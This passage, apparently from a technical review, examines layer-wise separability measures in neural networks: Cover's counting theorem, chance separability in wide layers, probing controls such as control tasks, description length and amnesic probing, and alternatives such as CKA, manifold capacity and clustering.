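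2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)].

For four points in the plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are XOR and its reverse.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proves the count of separable labellings by adding one point at a time. Suppose a line separates three labelled points in the plane, and we add a fourth. If some separating line passes through the new point, shifting that line slightly to one side or the other gives the point either label. Otherwise, every separating line gives it the same label. All 8 labellings of the first three points are separable, and 6 of them allow a separating line through the fourth, so four points have 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings.

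Dividing the count by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable. This share equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. It is 1 for up to d + 1 points and 1/2 for 2d + 2 points. Many authors quote d and 2d instead, because they consider only hyperplanes through the origin, for which the sum stops one term earlier. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) uses this convention. The difference hardly matters in wide layers.

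The share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate falls quickly near 50% as the number of points grows. In 100 dimensions, it is about 95% for 180 points, 50% for 202 and 6% for 225.

### Small samples in wide layers

Zhang and colleagues scored 500 images in their larger networks, where many layers output thousands of numbers per image. In 499 or more dimensions, 500 points in general position are linearly separable under every labelling, even a random one. Some linear function equals exactly 1 on one class and 0 on the other. D-LSM and the exact LS*, LS0, LS1 and normalised LS2 are then all 1, and the best Fisher ratio is infinite. Each of these scores would be the same at every such layer.

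Real hidden-layer outputs are often not in general position, which lowers the number of linearly separable labellings. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that if the outputs lie in a subspace, its dimension replaces the number of units in the count. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) treats data made of several low-dimensional pieces, and shows that the number of points at which half the labellings remain separable is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any piece. This threshold has to hold even for samples that fall entirely within one piece, so points spread over many pieces may allow more separable labellings.

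A researcher can check for complete saturation by appending a 1 to each of the N output vectors, stacking them as the rows of a matrix, and computing its rank. If the rank is N, a linear function can take any chosen values on the points, so every labelling is separable. If the rank is lower, some weighted sum of the rows is zero with at least one nonzero weight. A labelling that puts the points with positive weights in one class and those with negative weights in the other is then not separable by any hyperplane.

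In a narrow layer of 64 units, the chance that a random labelling of 500 points is linearly separable is below one in 10^60, so exact separation there cannot be an accident. But chance can still inflate graded scores such as accuracy. Under random labels, a hyperplane can nearly always separate the first 100 of the 500 points, and on average it gets half of the other 400 right, so the best linear accuracy is at least about 60%, not 50%.

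The mean-difference shortcut, which doesn't search for the best direction, usually stays below 1 even in wide layers. It also has a chance level, because the class means differ slightly even when the labels are random. With random labels, Gaussian outputs with covariance matrix Σ and n images per class have a Fisher ratio of about D/n along the mean difference, where D = (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²) is an effective number of dimensions. With 250 images per class, normalised LS2 on random labels is about 0.09 when D is 25 and 0.94 when D is 4,000.

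### Rare classes are easier still

In one-vs-rest scoring, positive labels are rare, which makes separation by chance easier. If only one point is positive, a hyperplane only has to cut off that point. Baldi and Vershynin (2021) note in *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* that this is always possible when the points are corners of a cube.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner developed a method for calculating the capacity α, the number of random points per dimension at which separation stops being likely. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (2022) gives the formula for a share f of positive labels. With no required margin and inputs centred on zero, it reduces to

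1/α = f × G(b) + (1 − f) × G(−b),

where G(b) is the average of max(0, t + b)² over a standard Gaussian variable t, and the threshold b takes the value that makes the right-hand side smallest. For balanced labels the best b is 0 and G(0) is 1/2, so α = 2, in agreement with Cover's theorem.

Baldi and Vershynin prove a simpler threshold, 2fα ln α = 1, for the limit in which points greatly outnumber dimensions. The table compares the two formulas.

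| Share of positive labels | Example | α from Gardner's formula | α from the simpler threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | two equal classes | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1/10 | one class of ten | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 1/100 | one class of 100 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| 1/200 | one class of 200 | 32.7 | 29.5 |

A set of 500 randomly labeled images becomes linearly separable at about 250 dimensions when the labels form two equal classes, but at about 128 dimensions when one of ten classes is separated from the rest.

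The effect is much larger in the vision transformer that Wei and colleagues studied, where each class contains 500 of the 100,000 training images. If the outputs were Gaussian, random labels this rare would be separable in about 3,100 dimensions. The output vectors had at least 19,200 dimensions, and many classes had certificates of separability before any training. A certificate on the training images is therefore weak evidence that training arranged the outputs by class. The number of certificates later rose, probably because separating boundaries became easier to find, perhaps as their margins grew.

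These calculations assume that each point's label is independent of the others. In a dataset with many altered copies of each image, all copies of an image share a label and must fall on the same side of the hyperplane. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) derives the capacity for such groups and finds that large groups strongly limit the advantage of rare labels.

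### Evidence from language models and untrained networks

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this kind of saturation occurs in language-model probing. They used six two-class text datasets and took outputs from 28 layers. For each of the 168 dataset-layer pairs, they trained linear support vector machines with very large penalties for errors. A support vector machine classified all the training examples correctly in 152 pairs, and a perceptron did so in 144.

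Gao and colleagues call this a diagnostic rather than a certificate because the solver gave convergence warnings in many runs. But a poorly converged solver is more likely to miss a separating hyperplane than to wrongly report zero errors, so the true number is probably at least 152.

The table lists these counts next to the held-out accuracy of Gao and colleagues' own probe, a logistic classifier with tuned regularisation. Each accuracy is averaged over layers, and the range is across six language models.

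| Dataset | Layers separable on training data | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 28 of 28 | 85–94% |
| STSA | 26 of 28 | 88–93% |
| Cities | 26 of 28 | 88–97% |
| HateXplain | 26 of 28 | 71–77% |
| Common | 24 of 28 | 69–74% |
| CounterFact | 22 of 28 | 69–85% |

STSA and HateXplain have the same number of separable layers, but their held-out accuracies differ by more than ten percentage points. Most layers perfectly separate the training examples in Common, but the probe misclassifies more than a quarter of new examples.

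A probe can classify new data accurately even when the layer has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio fitted probes throughout a small convolutional network for MNIST while its weights were still random. Test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers, with most of the improvement coming at the first ReLU. The random convolutions and activations had made the digits easier for a linear classifier to tell apart. Memorisation cannot explain the result, since the probes had not seen the test images.

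### A measurement protocol

No single check deals with all of these problems, so a study of separability curves needs several:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fit the hyperplane on some images and score it on others | separation that holds only for the images used in the fit |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure | scores that any labelling would reach |
| Score an untrained copy of the network | gains due to the architecture and random weights |
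| Give every layer the same number of dimensions | changes due to layer width alone |
| Use several sample sizes | conclusions that depend on having few images |
| Repeat with different random seeds | differences no larger than random variation |

Held-out images are necessary because hyperplanes that separate the training set can give a new point different labels. Cover calculated how often this happens when every separable labelling is equally likely. For N training points in d dimensions, with d large and N above 2d, the probability is about d/(N − d). With 500 images and 100 units, about a quarter of new points are ambiguous in this way. With fewer than 2d images, nearly all of them are. To test LS* on held-out images, a researcher can choose the direction using one set of images and count the correctly ordered pairs in another.

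The split must also keep related examples together. CounterFact contains several statements about the same subject, so a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject in the same set, their probe's lead over xRFM, a nonlinear method, shrank from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01.

Scoring each layer again with shuffled labels gives its chance level at its actual width, rank and sample size, without assuming that its outputs are in general position. The shuffle should preserve class sizes, because rare classes are easier to separate. Control tasks apply a similar idea to probes. If the true and shuffled labels both give an exact score of 1, the sample is too small for the score to show what the layer has learned.

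The untrained copy should have the same architecture and go through the same procedure. The difference between its curve and the trained network's is the change due to training. A researcher who made this comparison for Alain and Bengio's network would not attribute the fall from 8% to 2% to training.

### What pooling distorts

Alain and Bengio suggest three ways to reduce the number of features: a fixed random subset, a learned projection, or pooling over image positions. A random projection is another option that uses no labels. Using the labels to choose the most useful units defeats the purpose of reducing the features, because the choice itself helps fit the labels. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025) examines how much this choice can raise a perceptron's capacity and warns that apparent regularities may come from accidental patterns in random labels.

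Average pooling removes information about position, so it can destroy linear separability. Suppose a channel has two positions and outputs (1,0) for class A and (0,1) for class B. The classes are separable before pooling, but both have an average of 1/2. Maximum pooling is nonlinear and can create separability. If class A consists of (2,−2) and (−2,2) and class B is (0,0), no line separates them. After maximum pooling, class A becomes 2 and class B becomes 0, so a threshold separates them.

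Pooling also affects layers unequally. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 experiment, pooling combined 784 positions per channel in the early blocks but only 49 in the last ones. If location matters for the classes, pooling removes more useful information from the early layers, and the measured curve rises more steeply than the true one. Comparing pooled outputs with random projections of the full outputs to the same dimension would show how much the curve depends on pooling.

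### Sample sizes and seeds

The common dimension should be small enough that chance separation is rare at the chosen sample size. For 500 images in two equal classes, 50 dimensions would be small enough, since half of all labellings are already inseparable at 102 points. A curve of the score against sample size is more informative than one value. Most pairs of MNIST digits are linearly separable in the raw pixels of the training set, with about 12,000 images per pair and 784 pixels per image. That is roughly 15 images per dimension, far above the limit of 2 for random labellings, so the separation reflects real structure that the images have before any layer processes them.

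Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples while keeping the layer width fixed. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, predictions based on the ratio of examples to dimensions had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with held-out accuracy. Studies should therefore report this ratio for every layer.

Error bars on the curve can support a claim about an architecture or a training method only if they include the variation across several networks trained from different starting weights. Gao and colleagues repeated their accuracy tests with five random splits of the data, and Wei and colleagues repeated their search for hyperplanes with five seeds, but neither kind of repetition measures that variation.

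### Separation without use

A layer can pass all these checks even if later layers do not use the direction that separates its classes. Suppose two units both output 1 for class A and 0 for class B, but the next layer gives the second unit a weight of zero. The second unit alone separates the classes perfectly, including on new images, but changing its output never changes the network's decision. To detect this, a researcher must run a causal test, which means changing the hidden-layer outputs and observing the effect on the decision.

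A high score doesn't show which features separate the classes. If most photographs of aeroplanes contain sky and most photographs of cars contain road, a hyperplane based on the background can score as well as one based on the shape of the object. Held-out photographs from the same source would contain the same backgrounds, so accuracy on them would not distinguish the two.

The fitted direction may also vary with the sample. Gao and colleagues repeatedly removed a random 20% of their data and refitted a logistic probe with fixed regularisation. They averaged the cosine similarity between the resulting directions over layers, and the median across 18 model-dataset combinations was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical directions. Tuning the regularisation raised the median to 0.90. However, the network may not use a direction even if it is stable across samples.

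## How do these scores compare with trained probes and other layer-wise methods?

Some separability scores are close to linear probes. For two classes of equal size, the direction that maximises LS2 is the one a linear classifier finds by least squares, and D-LSM requires training to find a hyperplane. Fitting such a direction on some images and scoring it on others is linear probing. Scores that don't search for a hyperplane, such as GDV and the scores along the mean-difference direction, are the real alternatives to probes.

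A score that needs no training is not always faster to compute than a trained probe. For 2,000 images and 1,000 units, GDV compares about 2 million pairs of images, which takes about 2 billion squared differences. Training a two-class probe for 30 passes over the same images takes about 120 million multiplications. Scores along the mean-difference direction take only a few million operations. With many classes, GDV can be faster than a probe, because a probe needs a set of weights for each class, while the number of pairs depends only on the number of images.

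Direct scores have fewer settings than trained probes. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) lists regularisation, the optimiser, early stopping and the split into training and test data among the choices that affect a probe. GDV needs no tuning or fitting, so a researcher can compute it directly on new images, but its definition still includes choices, such as rescaling every coordinate separately.

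Schilling and colleagues say an advantage of GDV is that it can be computed for classes other than those the network learned. Alain and Bengio point out that probes can also be trained on other classes. Probes are easier to interpret, because an accuracy of 80% means that the probe misclassifies one image in five, while a GDV of −0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular number of errors. A probe also gives researchers a direction that they can test by intervening on the network.

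### Does a probe distort the network?

Schilling and colleagues have a more basic objection to probes. Measuring accuracy at a hidden layer requires adding and training a classification layer, and they argue that the result describes a "distorted system" instead of the original layers.

Alain and Bengio block the gradient between the probe and the network, so training the probe doesn't change the layers below it, and the hidden-layer outputs are exactly the same with or without it. Schilling and colleagues cite the abrupt changes in GDV at the last two layers of a pretrained ResNet-50 as evidence that an added layer disturbs these outputs. But those two layers are part of the network itself, so the changes can't be an effect of adding a probe.

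Probe accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the layer, so a high value may reflect what the probe has learned. Researchers have developed several ways to address this problem, mostly in studies of language models.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

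| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer barely improves on the linear one for real tags, but it memorises random tags much better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. For linear probes, accuracy is slightly higher on layer 1, but selectivity is clearly higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from layer 1, which would help a probe memorise.

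*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text, for example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity contradicted its other evidence. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

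### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the layer's outputs. In the online version, the sender transmits the first few labels uncompressed. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. A label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p.

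Suppose that probes on two layers both eventually assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct one of two classes. The probe on the first layer reaches this level after two labels, and the probe on the second after four. Until then, each label takes one bit to encode. Encoding eight labels therefore takes 2.9 bits on the first layer and 4.6 bits on the second, although the final accuracy is the same.

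Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real tags. The random tags had higher accuracy in eight of ten probe settings, but took more bits to send in all ten.

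Description length also distinguishes trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but the code for the random network was 53% longer. But Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, and it was shorter for the random network in one of 14 comparisons.

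### Removing what the probe finds

Even a selective probe with a short code may find information that the network does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in BERT by removing a property and checking whether the model could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected the outputs to remove the directions it used, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than always guessing the most common label.

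A probe was 85% accurate at predicting whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing. Removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%, so the later part of the model didn't seem to need it. A probe for broad parts of speech was 92% accurate, and removing that information lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%.

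Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and how well the model predicted words after the property was removed was only 0.09. However, ranking the properties by damage to word prediction gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, from 738 for grammatical dependencies down to 22 for phrase endings. The damage ranking may therefore partly reflect how much of each vector the method erased.

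Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, confirmed that this is a serious problem. They repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random projections did more damage than targeted ones. They got cleaner results by removing only the differences between class means. For grammatical dependencies, this meant removing 41 directions instead of 779. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after removing 41 random directions.

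*LEACE* (2023) proves that if all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can have a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores its input. Removing the differences between class means is therefore enough to prevent a linear probe from doing better than that baseline. The result holds for every convex loss, including log loss, but not for accuracy, because a single outlier can make the class means equal even when a linear boundary classifies nearly every point correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't cover the area under the ROC curve either, and that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the removed information.

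### Which corrections carry over to separability scores?

Control tasks are easy to apply to these scores. If an image dataset contains several altered copies of each photograph, all copies of the same photograph should share one random label, as they share one true label. The score with true labels minus the score with random labels then corresponds to selectivity.

Description length is harder to adapt because it requires probabilities. A simpler substitute is to fit a direction on samples of increasing size and plot its score on held-out images. If the curve rises early, a few examples are enough to find the separating direction.

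Removal requires a direction. The Fisher ratio, LS2 and the mean-difference shortcut provide one, but GDV does not. Removing the difference between two class means makes the Fisher ratio, LS1 and LS2 zero along every direction, so any separability that remains shows up only in scores such as LS* or the best linear accuracy. Passing the altered outputs through the remaining layers then shows whether the network's decisions depended on what was removed.

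### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly agree that probe accuracy measures what a probe can extract, not what the network uses, but they disagree about what to do next. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends reading accuracy together with the probe's complexity, and notes that information may be present even when a linear probe fails to find it. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that control tasks are insufficient because a flexible enough probe can succeed on outputs that have no relevant structure. It replaces the probe with a method that learns discrete symbols without labels.

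Other researchers still use probes, but with stricter controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predicted a success rate that varied with position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which features from sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate way of decomposing a layer's outputs, did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

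Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend steering as a causal test for probes. Steering adds a direction, often the mean-difference direction, to the hidden-layer outputs while the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes consistently, the direction probably influences it. They warn that the added vector may work through an unintended pathway and that a direction found on one dataset may fail on another.

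### Similarity between layers

Similarity measures compare two layers, or the same layer in two networks, without using labels. SVCCA keeps the directions in which each layer's outputs vary most, then finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each layer, that correlate as strongly as possible. Raghu and colleagues, who invented SVCCA, used it to compare snapshots of a network during training with the finished network. Alain and Bengio report that early layers in this comparison reached their final form well before later ones.

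Linear CKA works directly with the outputs. If the rows of X and Y are the centred outputs of two layers for the same inputs, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and a uniform rescaling.

Diego Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compared each layer of ResNet-152 with the output layer. Linear CKA rose steadily from the early layers onwards, while the share of an image's nearest neighbours that the two layers had in common rose sharply near the end. Doimo suggests that CKA responds to large-scale structure, such as the division between animals and objects, which appears well before the individual classes do.

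Linear CKA can fail to track changes in linear separability. For example, the four points (±10, ±1) are linearly separable if the sign of the second coordinate determines the class. A layer that drops the second coordinate destroys this separability, but its CKA with the original points is 0.99995. A layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 100 leaves the points just as separable, but its CKA is 0.02. SVCCA also fails to detect the loss in the first case if it keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, because the first coordinate alone explains that much.

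### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which points vary locally. One estimator divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the density is locally uniform, the logarithm of this ratio averages 1/d in d dimensions, so an average of 0.05 implies 20 dimensions.

Doimo found that intrinsic dimension on ImageNet photographs rose to a peak in the first third of AlexNet, VGG-19 and a vision transformer, then generally fell. As it fell, more of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class as the image.

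The two trends need not occur together, because intrinsic dimension is computed without the labels. Even in an untrained ResNet-152, it stayed below 40 at every hidden layer. In a ResNet-152 trained on MNIST, it hardly changed with depth, while the share of neighbours from the same class rose from about 78% to 100%.

### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how well classes stay linearly separable when a random projection reduces the number of dimensions. Chung, Cohen and colleagues developed the theory, which treats all the outputs for one class as a single object, or manifold. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which class manifolds in vision models became progressively easier to separate from layer to layer.

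For two classes, the calculation multiplies each output vector by +1 or −1 according to its class. All non-negative combinations of the resulting vectors form a cone. N* is the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector's projection onto this cone. It approximates the number of random dimensions needed for separation, and the capacity is 2/N*.

In the plane, a cone with an angle of θ radians has N* = θ/π + 1/2. The points (1, ±s) and (−1, ±s), with the class given by the first coordinate, show how capacity differs from accuracy:

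| s | Best linear accuracy | N* | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.56 | 3.55 |

Capacity can therefore distinguish layers that are all perfectly separable. But the rows differ only by an invertible linear map, so capacity depends on the scale of the coordinates. It also depends on where the origin is, because this version requires the hyperplane to pass through it.

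Chun and colleagues measured capacity in language models that solved nested true-or-false expressions step by step. Capacity for an intermediate answer peaked just before the model output it, then fell close to its value for random labels. A linear probe could still recover the answer with more than 90% accuracy during the next two steps. They interpret high capacity as a sign that information is ready for use, and high probe accuracy as a sign only that the model retains it.

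The measurements show that the two quantities diverge, but it would take an intervention to show that the model can't use an answer with low capacity. The measurements also come from one model over successive words, so they may not describe how capacity changes across the layers of an image classifier.

### Collapse onto class means

Neural collapse often appears in the last hidden layer late in training. The outputs for each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means become equally far apart, like the corners of a regular simplex. With ten collapsed classes, any two class means have a cosine similarity of −1/9, measured from their common centre.

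The shrinking can begin well before the last layer. The falling spread ratios in the tunnel and in He and Su's separation curves both reflect it. However, collapse is often incomplete. Doimo clustered the output-layer vectors of a VGG-19 for 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes. About 33,000 photographs were in medium-sized clusters, where the most common class made up 87% of the photographs on average. Most of the rest were in larger clusters that mixed several classes.

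Shrinking the spread within each class doesn't guarantee linear separability. If three classes collapse to points on a line, no hyperplane separates the middle one from the other two. A hyperplane can separate each collapsed class from all the others when the class means form a regular simplex. A study of collapse in earlier layers therefore needs to report how the means are arranged as well as the spread around them.

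### The Henze–Penrose statistic

Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, use a score based on neighbouring points. They join all the points of two classes by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects them, and count the links S between points of different classes. With n points in one class and m in the other, the statistic is

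H = 1 − S(n + m)/(2nm).

It is near 0 when the classes are thoroughly mixed and near 1 when they are well separated.

H can be high whatever the shape of the boundary between the classes. If ten points lie at each corner of a square and have XOR labels, only three links join different classes, and H is 0.85 even though no line separates them. H can also be low when a single cut classifies most points correctly. For classes {8, 20, 35} and {0, 1, 10}, H is 0, but one cut classifies five of the six points correctly.

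Waagen and colleagues measured H for every pair of classes in small convolutional networks. On raw pixels, H was between 0.9 and 1 for MNIST digits and between 0.05 and 0.8 for CIFAR-10, with cats and dogs among the hardest pairs. Before training, H hardly changed from layer to layer until the final fully connected one. In Alain and Bengio's untrained MNIST network, by contrast, probe error fell with depth. So random layers can help a linear classifier without changing which points are neighbours.

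When Waagen and colleagues trained the networks on random CIFAR-10 labels, the fully connected layers raised H from about 0 to about 1 on training images, but no layer consistently raised it on validation images. They conclude that the statistic identifies the layers responsible for memorisation. However, the last fully connected layer, which accounted for about 0.75 of the rise, is an affine map from 512 numbers to 10, so any classes that are linearly separable after it were already linearly separable before it. The map probably raised H by discarding directions unrelated to the labels, so that images with the same label became neighbours.

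### Clusters without labels

Clustering groups the outputs without using labels, which serve only to check the result. Doimo treats each well-defined peak in the density of points as a cluster. The adjusted Rand index then measures how well the clusters match the classes. It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings.

In ResNet-152, linear probe accuracy on 300 ImageNet classes rose almost linearly with depth. The clusters matched these classes only near the end:

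| Layer | Share of 30 nearest neighbours in the same class | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

A probe can draw a boundary through an evenly filled region, but clustering finds two groups only if the density drops between them.

Clustering can also reveal changes after probe accuracy stops improving. In ResNet-152, the accuracy of a probe that only distinguished animals from objects levelled off around layer 124 and stayed the same through layer 152. At layer 142, there were two large clusters, one mostly of animals and one mostly of objects. By layer 145, they had begun to split into groups such as dogs and insects, and by layer 152 there was roughly one cluster per class.

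In the vision transformer, the clusters began to match the 300 classes around block 13, about five blocks before probe accuracy levelled off. The final layer had about 605 clusters, roughly twice the number of classes, which means many classes were split across several clusters even though a linear classifier could identify them well.

These results depend on how the method estimates density. For the input layer of ResNet-152, one estimator found 4 clusters and another found 49. In VGG-19, a pooling layer brought two large clusters closer together without mixing their members. The algorithm merged them, and agreement with the animal–object labels fell.

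### Choosing a method

| Question about a layer | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does a hyperplane separate these particular points? | linear programme | with few points in many dimensions, the answer is almost always yes |
| How well can a linear classifier sort new inputs? | linear probe on held-out data, with control labels | the result depends on how the probe was fitted |
| How much data does a probe need? | description length | the result depends on the family of probes |
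| Does the network use this class information? | remove or add a direction and run the remaining layers | the change may affect other information |
| Do classes stay separable in fewer random dimensions? | manifold capacity | it depends on the scale of the coordinates and the origin |
| Are the classes compact and far apart? | GDV, or within-class relative to between-class spread | long, thin classes score badly even if a line separates them |
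| Are the classes distinct, whatever the shape of the boundary? | Henze–Penrose statistic | a high value does not imply linear separability |
| Do the outputs form groups without labels? | density-based clustering | the number of groups depends on the density estimator |
| In how many ways do the outputs vary locally? | intrinsic dimension | it ignores the classes |
| How similar are two layers or networks? | SVCCA or CKA | directions with high variance can hide the ones that separate the classes |

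## What have layer-wise separability scores been used for?

Researchers have used layer-wise scores to design, debug and train image classifiers, and more recently to find useful layers in language models. Few checked whether using the scores leads to better decisions than comparing accuracy on held-out data.

### Choosing depth

Schilling and colleagues propose reading the best depth off the GDV curve of a trained network, as the last layer at which GDV still improves rapidly. He and Su instead train networks of several depths and prefer the one with the lowest separation fuzziness. Their best depths were 6 for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, counting the output layer. In hidden layers, the two rules give similar answers:

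| Dataset | End of rapid GDV improvement | Lowest fuzziness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 |

Both rules prescribe more layers for harder datasets, but neither is based on a comparison with validation accuracy. Schilling and colleagues could have made this comparison with their CIFAR-10 networks of four depths, but they compared only the GDV curves. He and Su measured fuzziness on 1,000 training images, and results on training images are a weak guide to accuracy on new ones. For example, their normally trained and partly frozen networks both classified every training image correctly but differed in test accuracy.

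The fuzziness rule also saves little work, because it requires a trained network at every candidate depth. Measuring the validation accuracy of those networks would take only one more pass over some held-out images.

The GDV rule could save work because it needs only one deep network, but its result for CIFAR-10 is ambiguous. Rapid improvement ended at layer 10, but slower improvement continued to layer 15, which Schilling and colleagues take as a sign that more layers would separate the classes further. Linear probes suggest far fewer layers, about four in the perceptrons of the tunnel-effect study.

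For width, Schilling and colleagues recommend the narrower of two networks if their GDV curves coincide. He and Su found that 20 units per layer were too few to separate the Fashion-MNIST classes well in an eight-layer network, and that wide layers worked better at the start of the network than at the end. Both groups again used the separability score itself as the criterion. A fair test would choose depth and width by each group's rule and by validation, then compare test accuracy over several datasets and random seeds.

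### Finding unused layers

Alain and Bengio used probes to find a fault that did not show in the training loss. They deliberately built an MNIST classifier too deep to train normally, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each. They then added a skip connection past the first half of the network, which allowed ordinary gradient descent to train it.

Probes after 2,000 training batches showed that the network had learned to classify digits but was still using only its second half. The first half had nonzero weights, but no useful signal passed through it.

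This demonstration is clear, but it uses a single network designed to fail, and a later snapshot might have looked different. A linear probe can also miss information that later layers could extract. To confirm the fault, a researcher could cut the connection from the first half to the second and check whether accuracy stays the same. This test is needed because layers in a tunnel also barely change probe accuracy, yet resetting them does substantial damage.

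Alain and Bengio also examined Inception v3, which has an auxiliary classifier attached partway through to help with training. They wanted to know whether this branch learned faster than the main one. The auxiliary branch's error was lower early in training, but only slightly.

Separability checks are fast on a trained network if the researcher saves the hidden-layer outputs first. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through the network, but could read the saved outputs for about 6,000 images per second from disk. Fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, but only the first has to run the network, so that pass takes most of the time.

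### Training hidden layers to separate the classes

A probe leaves the network unchanged because its gradient stops at the probe. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Hidden classification layers*, let the gradient through. They attached a linear classifier to each hidden layer except the last, which already feeds the output layer, and trained the whole network to minimise

E_out + λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + … .

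E_out is the log loss at the output, E_j is the log loss of the classifier on hidden layer j, and λ_j is the weight on E_j. Setting every λ_j to zero gives ordinary training.

They tested three convolutional networks: LeNet-5, a network with three convolutional layers that they call the Hinton network, and ResNet-18. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without and with the hidden losses. "Augmented" means they also trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images.

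| Dataset | LeNet-5 | Hinton network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 → 99.2 | 98.7 → 99.4 | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.6 → 90.8 | 92.1 → 92.6 | 92.3 → 93.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.2 → 71.5 | 81.2 → 83.3 | 86.3 → 89.0 | 94.4 → 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.9 → 38.4 | 52.5 → 53.3 | 60.1 → 63.6 | 74.7 → 75.4 |

Accuracy rose in all 13 comparisons, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The smallest gains mean little because, with 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 94%, the standard error of the difference between two networks is about 0.3 points if their errors are independent. The largest gains are well above this standard error, but the results don't include the variation between training runs. The new networks also had an advantage in tuning because Apicella and colleagues searched over the weights λ_j as well as the learning rate.

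Augmentation reduced the gain for ResNet-18 from 2.7 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.5 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the hidden losses work as regularisation. The smaller gains fit this explanation, since augmentation also reduces overfitting and so leaves less for those losses to correct.

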